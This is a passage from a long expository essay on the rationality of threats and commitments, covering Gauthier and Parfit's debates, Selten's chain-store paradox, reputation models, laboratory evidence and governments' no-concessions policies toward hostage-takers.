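|---|---|---|---|
| Intending to drink the toxin | No money, no illness | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Drink it |
| Promising to return help with the harvest | Harvests alone | Receives help and gives it | Give the help |
| Threatening to neglect the lane, once the neighbour has stopped helping | Maintains the lane alone | Has no usable lane | Maintain the lane |
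| Threatening nuclear retaliation, once an attack has come | At worst, suffers the attack | Suffers the attack and the effects of retaliating | Hold back |

A commitment can pass the test without being the best one available. Suppose the farmer offers $100 for something his neighbour would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to him, he should pay what he offered. Nobody would do business with a buyer who refused to pay whenever he decided he could have offered less.

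Gauthier changed his mind about threats because a failed threat gives the person who made it new information. When the neighbour turns up to help with the harvest, the farmer's assurance has worked. But when the enemy attacks, the leader learns that her threat has not worked, however reasonable it was to make it, and she disregards this if she retaliates anyway.

The test also rules out some useful assurances, as Gauthier shows with a variation on the harvest. In this version, exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing, and he gets 5 if the neighbour doesn't help. A firm promise has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, which is more than 5, so he would like to make one. But he will find out what the exchange is worth before he has to return the help, and if it is worth nothing, the test requires him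 to break his word.

The neighbour can work out that the farmer will keep his promise only in the good case. He gets 10 if he helps and the farmer returns the help, nothing if he helps and the farmer doesn't, and 9 if he doesn't help. Helping therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 for him, which is less than 9, so he stays at home. Under the 1984 theory the farmer would keep his promise in either case, so both men would expect to do better.

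Gauthier can justify more threats by considering policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose money on a particular occasion, but the firm should still do it if the policy as a whole leaves it better off than having no such policy. A policy worth $1 million to the firm, for example, can justify a price war that costs $200,000.

Apocalyptic threats fail even this more generous test. The harm from carrying one out would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could ever gain, so a rational person can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier accepts that such a person may suffer a disaster that the threat would have prevented. He also suggests that threats may be useful only against people who aren't fully rational, since the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

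MacIntosh doubts that the new theory is an improvement. In the nuclear example above, a leader who follows it can't make the threat, so she accepts an expected loss of 10 when she could have reduced it to 1.2. He compares her to someone who tries to limit the worst possible outcome instead of getting the best average result. He also argues that the theory contradicts itself. The leader could pay someone to brainwash her into wanting revenge, which would make her threat sincere and probably prevent a war. The theory recommends this because it would make her life go better, but also forbids it because it would give her an irrational intention.

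Parfit's account of rationality avoids this contradiction. He thinks it can be rational for people to make themselves act irrationally, and he uses the desert island to show it.

### The threat over a coconut

Parfit first told the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has become a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. Her only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, since he will then see that threatening her is pointless. (If both were still choosing their dispositions, it could matter who settled on one first.) She becomes a threat-ignorer, but then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

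According to Parfit, it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but it would be irrational to ignore this threat. She knows that she will die if she refuses, and she would lose almost nothing by handing over the coconut. It was bad luck that a good disposition led her into this situation, and she has no reason to make the result worse.

Gauthier initially held that she should refuse. If she had good reason to think that the disposition would make her life go better, acting on it was rational, even if she died as a result. He later weakened this principle by requiring that she also have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had in fact made her life go better. The coconut threat shows her that it hasn't, so she may give in.

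Parfit then supposes that she would have died some time ago if she had not been a threat-ignorer, perhaps because she would have obeyed a fatal order. The disposition has then been good for her on the whole, even if it now kills her, because it has given her extra years of life. Gauthier's weaker principle therefore implies that she should refuse the coconut. But she has already had those years, whether or not she refuses. The policies in Gauthier's 1994 paper seem open to the same objection, because she would still be better off than if she had never adopted a policy of ignoring threats.

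Someone might reply that she would rather die than be a slave. To exclude this, Parfit has a rescue party land on the beach, so she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. He argues that even Gauthier must now agree that she should try to get rid of her disposition. If it would be irrational to keep the disposition, it is hard to see why acting on it would be rational. If she can't bring herself to hand over the coconut, Parfit allows that this might excuse her from some kinds of criticism, but he doesn't think it makes her refusal rational.

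She might have avoided the problem with a more flexible disposition, such as ignoring every threat except those that would be disastrous to ignore. Gauthier replies that any exception could make the disposition less valuable before any threat is made. This is plausible on the island, because the threatener would see the exception and make only threats of that kind. Parfit is willing to assume that only a disposition without exceptions would have protected her.

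Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. She could then hand over the coconut, but this change would undermine the main purpose of his theory, which was to show that it is rational to keep agreements. Being trustworthy is useful while people are deciding whether to make an agreement with you. Once they have done their part, you may do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break your promise in secret, which would be rational on this version of the theory.

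### Schelling's armed robber

Parfit takes his other main example from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it may not save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The father takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can then see that threats are useless and that the man is in no state to call the police, which makes him less likely to kill anyone. Before the robber leaves, the father beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

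Both philosophers agree that taking the drug was rational. Gauthier thinks the crazy behaviour was rational too, because it convinced the robber that threats wouldn't work. Parfit changes the case so that the robber watches the father take the drug and already knows its effects. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Under Gauthier's theory it is still rational, because it results from a disposition that benefits the father. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, since the father might even burn the manuscripts because he believes that doing so is irrational.

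This is a strong objection to the claim that every act from a useful disposition is rational. It is weaker against the narrower claim that people should do what they had to intend to do to get a benefit. To win the money, the contestant has to intend to drink the toxin, but the father never had to intend to burn anything. Gauthier's 1994 test concerns only intentions and commitments, so it can treat the two cases differently. The coconut case is still a problem for the narrower claim, because the target did intend to ignore threats.

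### Resolute choice

The two philosophers would give much the same advice to someone who has not yet received a threat. As Parfit points out, acquiring a useful disposition is an act with good effects, so the ordinary theory of self-interest recommends it. Their disagreement about later acts could still matter in practice. If people can't intend to do what they believe is irrational, a leader who agrees with Gauthier could decide to retaliate, but one who agrees with Parfit may need drugs or hypnosis before she can deter anyone.

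Parfit grants that it might therefore pay to believe Gauthier's theory, but says this wouldn't make the theory true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that such beliefs could be false. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that only people called Bertie who are wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally.

The best defence of Gauthier is that rational action doesn't work like true belief. A useful belief can be false because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. Gauthier sees no comparable standard for acts. He thinks an act is rational if one would choose it by deliberating in a good way, and a way of deliberating is good if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and the opportunities it creates. People who always do what is best from now on can never win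 the million in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Kavka thinks drinking the toxin is irrational, while Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Levy is not persuaded, because intending to drink the toxin earns a million dollars but drinking it earns nothing, so the reason for forming the intention is not a reason for carrying it out. He also rejects the suggestion that the contestant has made a binding promise to himself. The promise was meant only to serve the contestant's own interests, and by tomorrow afternoon breaking it serves them better.

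The American philosopher Edward McClennen developed a more general theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He added resolute choice to Strotz's two remedies for a future change of mind. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because he resolved to.

Such an agent rejects backward induction's assumption that people should choose at each point as if the decision problem had started there. In the toxin puzzle, a person who considers only plans he will later be willing to follow gives up the million. A person who binds himself wins it but spends a night on the couch and is ill for a day, while a resolute person wins it and has only the day's illness.

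As Levy notes, McClennen sees the puzzle as a problem of coordination within one person. Tonight you want the million and tomorrow you will want to avoid the illness, but even tomorrow you will be better off with the million and the illness than with neither. Resolute choice therefore benefits you at both times, as it does the farmer who returns his neighbour's help.

This argument gives little support to refusing the coconut. By the time the threat comes, the target would be better off if she had never become a threat-ignorer, or at least if she stopped being one now. To defend her refusal, one has to say that she should still follow the best policy after it has turned out badly, as supporters of FDT later argued. Gauthier similarly argued in 1984 that a leader whose deterrent has failed should carry out her threat, because the expected value of her policy depended on her willingness to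 do so. Parfit replies "So what?" and asks why she should stick to the policy now.

### Changing what the agent wants

According to MacIntosh, both Gauthier and his critics overlook that the agent's preferences can be changed. MacIntosh keeps the orthodox rule that people should always do what best serves their preferences at the time, but he argues that sometimes the best way to serve a preference is to replace it.

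The leader who wants only to minimise harm is in this position, because an enemy who knows this has no reason to fear retaliation. She should therefore change her preference, so that she wants to minimise harm unless she is attacked, and to retaliate if she is. The enemy will see the change and probably leave her alone. If he attacks anyway, she will most want to retaliate. She never has to act against what she wants, even when she changes her preference, because the change serves her original aim of minimising harm.

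This also answers Vorobej's objection. After an attack, a leader who still wants above all to minimise harm has every reason to drop her retaliatory disposition, but one who has come to want retaliation has no such reason, because dropping the disposition would prevent it.

Kavka and Lewis had considered a similar proposal and objected that a new desire to retaliate might conflict with the leader's other desires, so holding back would still be rational overall. MacIntosh replies that the leader has to revise her whole set of preferences until retaliation after an attack outranks everything else.

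People can sometimes satisfy a preference by giving it up. MacIntosh imagines someone who will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want very badly not to have it. Changing your preference gets you what you originally wanted if you wanted only to own the thing, but not if you also wanted to enjoy owning it. He compares the first case to making a will, since people want their families to inherit their money even though they won't be there to enjoy the result.

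Schwarz's example of a proud target, who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit, relies on the same idea. But the preference MacIntosh describes is more selective than pride, since it is a preference to retaliate only against enemies whom the threat made less likely to attack. If the leader discovers that nothing she did could have influenced her attacker, she has no reason to retaliate.

MacIntosh also claims that fully rational people wouldn't need hypnosis or drugs to make the change. Their desires would adjust automatically whenever this helped to bring about what they wanted, much as their beliefs adjust to new evidence. The comparison is doubtful, because evidence gives people a reason to think that a belief is true, whereas the leader's only reason for wanting retaliation is that the desire would be useful. Parfit observes that it is hard to acquire a belief for that kind of reason,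 and desires may be no easier. MacIntosh replies that people whose desires don't adjust in this way are to that extent irrational, but even if he is right, that doesn't help them deter anyone.

Applied to Parfit's island, the same proposal would make the target care more about defying threats than about staying alive. She would then refuse the coconut and die, even with the rescue party on the beach, and this would be rational by her new preferences. Parfit could answer that dying is bad for her whatever she now wants, because he judges her choice by her interests. MacIntosh denies that any fixed standard of a good life can guide a rational person through such cases.

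## A target who expects many threats

The woman on Parfit's island is about to be rescued, so dying over a coconut can't protect her from later threats. Refusing could protect a target who expects more threats, because later threateners may see how it responds to this one. They can look at what the target has done before, so they don't need to be good at prediction. Economists have studied this situation using the example of a chain store that faces a series of new competitors.

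### Selten's chain store

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain with one branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in a fixed order whether to open a shop, and everyone sees all earlier decisions. When a competitor opens, the chain store either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both of them. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, uses these payoffs for each town:

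| What happens in the town | Chain store gets | Competitor gets | Equivalent in a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 | No threat |
| The competitor enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 | The target pays |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 | The target refuses and suffers the harm |

Compared with being left alone, the target is 3 worse off if it pays and 5 worse off if it refuses. The threatener gains 1 if the target pays and loses 1 if it refuses. The translation is imperfect because the chain store starts the price war itself, whereas a threatener inflicts the harm on the target. It therefore assumes that the threatener is certain to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

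A target who pays all 20 threateners earns 40, and one whom they all leave alone earns 100. Backward induction rules out refusing the first few threats to scare off the rest. When the twentieth threat comes, there is nobody left to scare, so the target pays and gets 2 instead of 0. The twentieth threatener foresees this and will make the threat whatever happened earlier. Refusing the nineteenth threat therefore can't prevent the twentieth, so the target pays the nineteenth threatener as well. The same argument applies to every earlier threat. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 threateners make their threats and the target always pays.

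Similar reasoning protected the target from Schwarz and Sonin's uncommitted blackmailer. But here the threatener will certainly carry out the threat, and the induction removes the target's reason to refuse.

Selten accepted that the induction was valid, but he wrote that in the chain store's place he "would follow deterrence theory" (quoted in Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023, *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*). In his experience, mathematically trained people recognize that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

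Trockel shows why they might. Suppose that the first seven competitors enter and the store fights them all. The eighth must then decide whether to trust the proof that the store will share or the evidence that it fights. If the next nine stay out, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from them, more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing in all 20 towns, so the fighting that looked irrational will have been profitable. But Selten's induction requires the eighth competitor to expect the store to share, however often it has fought.

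Selten's own explanation was that human rationality is limited. He suggested that people make decisions at three levels (routine, imagination and reasoning) and that they make the final decision at the routine level. A person can then follow the induction at the reasoning level without acting on it.

### A small doubt about the target

In a different explanation, the players are still fully rational but have slightly less information. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should assign probabilities to each other's later choices instead of treating them as certain. Two papers published together in 1982 developed this idea into a theory of reputation.

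Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that the threateners are not quite sure what the target wants. The target is probably an ordinary one, who loses more by refusing than by paying. But there is a small chance that it is stubborn and would rather refuse even if no other threat were coming, like the proud target that Schwarz described.

An ordinary target can now gain by imitating a stubborn one. Stubborn targets never pay, so if it pays even once, it shows that it is ordinary, and Selten's induction then applies to all the remaining threats. If it refuses, the threateners can't rule out that it is stubborn. When many threats could still come, the ordinary target would refuse, so the threateners don't threaten it.

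Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach much the same result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, the established firm always earns less by fighting than by sharing the market, but entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as "always fight" or "always share". They find that a reputation is worth more to a patient firm and to one that expects many more challenges.

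Selten's induction requires common knowledge that the target is ordinary, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Both papers drop this requirement. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with noticing how little doubt is needed to undermine the induction. Even if every threatener knows that the target is ordinary, the target still has a reputation to protect if they aren't sure that the others know it too. Each threatener can foresee that the target will want to protect that reputation, and may stay away.

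### How much doubt is enough

Suppose a threatener gains g if the target pays and loses c if it refuses. Making a threat is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below

b = g/(g + c).

This is the b in Kreps and Wilson's model, and it is separate from the b used earlier for the chance that a refuser receives a threat. In Selten's game the gain and the loss are both 1, so b is one half. Let p be the target's reputation, which is the probability that the threateners currently give to its being stubborn. When n threats remain, counting the present one, a threatener stays away if

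p > bⁿ.

Only a stubborn target refuses the last threat, so the chance of refusal is p, and the last threatener stays away if p is above b. An ordinary target will refuse the second-to-last threat only if doing so can raise its reputation to b, the level at which the last threatener might stay away. If the overall chance of refusal is q, a refusal raises the reputation from p to p/q, by Bayes' rule. This equals b when q = p/b. The second-to-last threatener stays away if q is above b, which means p is above b². Each earlier threat adds another factor of b to this threshold.

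If b is one half and there is a 1 per cent chance that the target is stubborn, threateners hold off while seven or more threats remain, because 0.5⁷ (0.78 per cent) is below 1 per cent and 0.5⁶ (1.56 per cent) is above it. In a series of 20, the first 14 threateners therefore do nothing. If the chance is one in a thousand, they hold off while ten or more threats remain. The table below gives the number of remaining threats at which deterrence begins.

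| Threatener's loss from a refusal | b | 10% chance of a stubborn target | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times its gain from payment | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Equal to its gain | 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| One ninth of its gain | 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |

The target's protection depends heavily on how much the threatener loses when a threat is refused. If it loses almost nothing, b is close to 1 and only a very long series of threats protects the target. For the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, b is only about 0.1 per cent, so even if she couldn't predict at all, a 1 per cent chance of meeting a stubborn target would deter her from making a single threat.

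The result also depends on how threateners interpret a refusal. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium in which threateners take refusal as a sign of weakness, so even a stubborn target pays at first. They exclude such equilibria by assuming that refusing never makes a target look less stubborn than paying, which seems reasonable.

### As the end approaches

With a 1 per cent reputation and b at one half, an ordinary target can't go on refusing once six threats remain. If threateners expected every target to refuse, they would learn nothing from a refusal, the reputation would stay at 1 per cent, and the next threatener would go ahead anyway. But the ordinary target can't always pay either. If ordinary targets always paid, a single refusal would prove that a target was stubborn and stop all later threats, so an ordinary target would want to refuse.

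In equilibrium, the ordinary target chooses at random. The sixth-from-last threatener faces a 32 per cent overall chance of refusal, which is below one half, so it makes the threat. If the target pays, it loses its reputation and pays the other five as well. If it refuses, its reputation rises to about 3.1 per cent, and the next threatener is indifferent between threatening and staying away. With Selten's payoffs, that threatener stays away two times in three. This saves the target an average of 2, which is exactly what it lost by refusing.

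If the threats continue and the target refuses each one, its reputation rises to 6.25, 12.5, 25 and finally 50 per cent. An ordinary target that has refused every earlier threat pays the last threatener.

### When the harm is much larger than the demand

The rule p > bⁿ assumes that the target gains more by preventing one later threat than it loses by refusing instead of paying. The target loses H − d more if it refuses, and it saves d for each threat it prevents, so the demand d must be more than half the harm H. Selten's payoffs meet this condition, since the target loses 3 by paying and 5 by refusing.

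The $1,000 game is far from meeting this condition. If the harm is certain, the target has to prevent 999 later demands to make up for one refusal. If the threatener carries out only 2 per cent of refused threats, the target has to prevent 19. Kreps and Wilson find that reputation still deters threats in these cases if the series is long enough, but the final stretch becomes longer and more complicated.

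An impatient target may never reach that point. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary target pays at once, however long the series, if it discounts money by more than d/H (in the notation of the threat game) from one threat to the next. This threshold is 0.1 per cent when the harm is certain. With one threat a year, an interest rate of 1 per cent would therefore make paying the better choice even if the threats never stopped. Reputation is a good reason to refuse large demands, or threats that probably won't be carried out, but a poor reason to accept near-certain ruin rather than pay a small sum.

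### A threatener who keeps coming back

The threats may all come from one party. Kreps and Wilson show that this changes nothing as long as the target knows what the threatener wants. If the target is unsure, a returning threatener can build a reputation too. Suppose it might be the type that would make the threat even if it knew the target would refuse. An ordinary threatener then has a reason to imitate that type, just as an ordinary target imitates a stubborn one.

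The result is a war of attrition. The threatener keeps threatening and the target keeps refusing, even though both lose each time, because whichever gives in first reveals that it is ordinary and does badly for the rest of the series. In each round, each has a small chance of giving in, so a long run of refused threats can occur even when both would rather stop.

### Evidence from the laboratory

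Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had one player act as a monopolist for eight periods, facing a different entrant in each. "Weak" monopolists earned more in a single period by giving way to an entrant, and "strong" ones earned more by fighting. The weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists and Selten's induction should apply most directly.

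This supports Selten's hunch about how people behave, but Jung and colleagues reject several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium. In that equilibrium, entrants stay away while many periods remain, so a monopolist should rarely have to fight early on. A monopolist can fight only if somebody enters, so some entrants must have been willing to test it.

Sundali (1995), in *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, found much less deterrence. His experiments varied the payoffs, the number of entrants and whether the chain store was anonymous. Entrants entered on 459 of 550 occasions, or 83 per cent. Some chain stores tried to deter them, mostly without success. Sundali suggests that deterrence might work with more entrants or larger payoffs, as the reputation models would also predict.

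Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that Jung and colleagues simplified the players' options too much for their results to reveal much about real markets. They add that a classroom version with several markets gave mixed results. In *Hunting Unicorns?* (2019), by Edlin, Roux and colleagues, the threat of price cuts did discourage a potential entrant and let the established firm charge monopoly prices. But those price cuts stayed above cost, so carrying out the threat was less damaging to the firm than a price war at a loss.

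Players may also build reputations without reasoning about hidden types. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning*, propose that entrants learn from experience and that some monopolists realise this and "teach" them to stay out. An entrant that has seen several fights expects another, whatever it believes about the monopolist's character. Their model predicted behaviour in repeated chain-store games better than the type-based approach.

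A larger test, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2005), used 28 sessions of entry games and of trust games, in which one player must decide whether to rely on another. The teaching model fitted the data much better than standard equilibrium models. Most of the long-term players anticipated how others would learn, and the short-term players became more sophisticated with experience. This suggests that a visible record of refusals can deter people who have never thought about whether the target is stubborn, but that the target may first have to refuse some threats and suffer the consequences.

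These subjects all played as firms or trading partners and could lose at most part of their earnings. None faced a harm a thousand times larger than the demand, so the experiments are better evidence about whether people learn from refusals than about whether a frightened target would refuse.

### Secret, final and unrepeatable threats

Reputation gives the target a reason to refuse that still holds after the threat has arrived. A CDT agent can refuse an early threat because refusing causes later threateners to stay away, so it needs no commitment or special decision theory. But this reason disappears when no later threatener will learn of the refusal.

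If a threat is secret, other threateners can't learn whether the target refused or paid, so a target can refuse in public and pay in private without damaging its reputation. A threatener who wants the money therefore has a reason to offer to keep quiet. But that threatener knows the target paid, and may return.

A final threat is a problem only if the target knows it is final, because Selten's induction starts from a known last threat. Milgrom and Roberts show that a firm facing an endless series of entrants can credibly fight every one, even if everyone knows its payoffs, although many other equilibria also exist.

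Trockel tries to show that a target can rationally refuse every threat, even when it knows which one is the last. In his version, the chain store decides how to respond in each town before learning whether the competitor will enter. He argues that this is the same decision as in Selten's version, because the response matters only if the competitor enters. The store can then plan to fight in every town, including the last, and competitors who expect this stay out. But if a competitor entered the last town anyway and the store could reconsider, it would do better to share. Trockel's solution therefore relies on something like a commitment that binds the store to its plan.

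When a threat can't be repeated, even a perfect public record has no further use. MacIntosh's superpowers and Schwarz's $1 blackmail victim both face such a threat. An ordinary target in Kreps and Wilson's model would pay the $1.

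## Kidnappers and governments that promise not to pay

When terrorists kidnap a country's citizen, its government has to think about later threats, because other kidnappers may learn how the case ended. The United States and Britain both promise to make no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, hoping to remove the motive for kidnapping their citizens. Under this promise, the government decides whether to pay but the hostage suffers the harm if it refuses, whereas one party had both roles in the $1,000 game.

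### Lapan and Sandler's model

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself in advance never to negotiate. Their game, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, has three steps:

1. The government chooses how much to spend on protection. Higher spending makes a kidnapping attempt more likely to fail before the kidnappers have secured any hostages.
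2. The kidnappers decide whether to make an attempt, given how likely it is to succeed and how likely they think the government is to give in.
3. If the attempt succeeds, the government sees who the hostages are and either concedes or refuses.

Let f be the probability that an attempt fails, and w the probability that the kidnappers assign to a concession. A concession is worth G to them, a refused demand is worth V, and a failed attempt costs them C. They make an attempt if

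(1 − f)(wG + (1 − w)V) > fC.

Before any kidnapping, the government would like w to be zero. Kidnappers who gain nothing from a refused demand could then only lose by trying, so the government would never have to keep its promise. But once they hold hostages, keeping the promise can't prevent that kidnapping. The government now knows who the hostages are, and it weighs the harm from refusing against the harm from conceding, including any damage to its reputation. If the hostages matter enough to it, it concedes. The kidnappers can foresee this, so unless something binds the government to its promise, w is the chance that they will capture hostages who matter that much.

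This example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, with deaths and political damage converted into money. A kidnapping attempt fails 40 per cent of the time, and a failure costs the kidnappers 1. A concession costs the government 5 and is worth 5 to the kidnappers. In four out of five successful kidnappings, refusing would cost the government 3, so it refuses. In the remaining fifth, the hostages are a group of schoolchildren and refusing would cost it 40, so a government that is free to choose concedes.

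If a refused demand is worth nothing to the kidnappers, an attempt against this government gains them 0.6 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so they go ahead. The government then expects to lose 0.6 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5) = 2.04. If the kidnappers know that the government is bound to refuse, they expect to lose 0.4 and stay away. The table also shows what happens if the publicity from a refused demand is worth 1 to them.

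| Value of a refused demand to the kidnappers | Government | Kidnappers' expected gain from an attempt | Government's expected loss | Failure rate needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decides case by case | 0.2 | 2.04 | 50% |
| 0 | Bound to refuse | −0.4 | 0 | None |
| 1 | Decides case by case | 0.68 | 2.04 | 64% |
| 1 | Bound to refuse | 0.2 | 6.24 | 50% |

If kidnappers gain nothing from a refused demand, the commitment deters them, but only if the government would refuse to pay even for the schoolchildren. In that case it would lose 5 by conceding and 40 by refusing, so only a penalty above 35 would make it keep its promise. If publicity is worth 1 to the kidnappers, they take hostages anyway. The commitment then triples the government's loss, because it must refuse to pay for the hostages it most wants back. The government would also need better protection, though less of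 it than a government that decides case by case.

Sandler and Arce name four conditions for a no-concessions promise to work: kidnappers believe it, both sides know the payoffs, kidnappers gain only from concessions, and protection is good enough to make their attempts fail. They find all four doubtful in practice. Sandler and Arce (2007), in *Terrorism*, count at least five assumptions and say they seldom hold. In the inequality, good protection can make up for another condition that fails. If V is zero, a promise that kidnappers fully believe deters them however weak the protection is. If V is positive, they stay away only if f is at least V/(V + C).

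The most important of these conditions is whether kidnappers gain from a refused demand, because a government can't remove that gain by committing more firmly to refuse. Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997), in *On the Rationality of Kidnaps, Blackguards, and Hostages*, note that publicity or martyrdom may be reward enough, whatever the government does. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, builds this into a model with two types of terrorist. A "kidnapper" takes hostages only if he expects a concession, while a "killer" always takes them and kills them even if the government pays. A promise to refuse can deter only the kidnapper. A government willing to pay a kidnapper has no reason to pay a killer, but it may not know which it faces.

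### Promises kept and broken

The American no-concessions policy began mainly as a way to stop other governments from leaving hostage negotiations to the United States, not as a deterrent. Jenkins (2018), who began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in the early 1970s, traces its origins in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* When guerrillas kidnapped the US ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Washington held that Brazil was responsible for getting him back, and Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange. In 1970, Uruguay refused to trade 150 prisoners for Dan Mitrione, an American public safety official. The United States considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but the kidnappers killed him.

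In March 1973, terrorists in Khartoum seized two American diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this demand, he replied that the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. According to Jenkins, Nixon's answer about this particular case then became general policy.

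Later governments did not always follow it. President Reagan promised in 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists, according to War on the Rocks. In 1985 and 1986, his administration secretly traded arms with Iran for the release of three Americans held in Lebanon. Kidnappers there took more hostages in the meantime. Israel has also had a policy of not negotiating, but Sandler and Arce report that it was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

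Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries by how often kidnappers obtained concessions (Jenkins gives the rates). One group was made up of ten countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, whose governments reportedly pay ransoms.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
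|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers obtained concessions slightly more often for Americans than for citizens of the ten countries that reportedly pay. Jenkins suggests that some of the concessions for Americans came from other governments and some from the secret dealings over Lebanon. A kidnapper who looked only at results would have had little reason to believe the American promise not to pay. After 2001, kidnappers obtained concessions for Americans less than half as often as for citizens of the ten countries.

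### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

In 2012 David Cohen, a senior US official responsible for countering terrorist finance, claimed that kidnappers preferred not to take Americans or Britons because they expected no ransom. Brandt and colleagues tested this claim with a statistical model in which kidnappings occur at random around an underlying rate. The rate can jump at dates estimated from the data, and it can change with kidnappers' earlier success in winning concessions.

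They find that such successes led to 64–87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26–57 per cent more over 1978–2013 as a whole. They conclude that by refusing, the United States and Britain avoided an 87 per cent rise in the median rate at which kidnappers took their citizens. Brandt and Sandler (2009) had already found, in *Hostage taking*, that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

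Some of the cases Jenkins studied fit these results. After Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, guerrillas kidnapped the Japanese consul general, then the German ambassador, then the Swiss one. Brazil released 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. In Argentina the government refused to negotiate, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in $1 million, as much as guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay got from about 30 bank robberies.

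Refusing to make concessions may not deter kidnappers, even if making them encourages kidnapping. Uruguay refused, and its guerrillas went on kidnapping, often for publicity and without making any demand. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, although their governments had responded differently. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it, though he admits he is "on soft ground."

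Ordinary kidnappings inside the United States support his emphasis on arrests. Families there routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnappings are uncommon because police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. In Lapan and Sandler's model, a high chance of payment does not attract kidnappers if f and C are high enough. Brandt and colleagues find, however, that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists carried out so many of the attacks.

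Jenkins also looked for a direct effect of the American policy in the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Terrorists took 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 94 from 2000 to 2016. That is an average of about eight a year, so few that the effect of a policy is hard to separate from that of a civil war in Lebanon or Colombia.

The think tank New America compared countries instead. Its paper *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses public sources to list 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

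These totals are hard to interpret because they don't account for how many of each country's citizens live or travel near kidnappers, which matters more than the country's population. Britain refuses to pay and France pays, yet they have similar populations and had almost the same number of people kidnapped, which suggests that refusing makes no difference. But the United States, which also refuses, has almost five times as many people as France and had fewer than twice as many hostages, which suggests that refusing reduces kidnappings.

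### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues ask what happened to a group of countries after kidnappers won concessions. New America asks whether kidnappers took more people from countries that pay than from countries that refuse. Both answers could be right. If a French ransom persuades a group to kidnap more Westerners of every nationality, concessions lead to more kidnappings, but French citizens aren't necessarily kidnapped more often than Britons.

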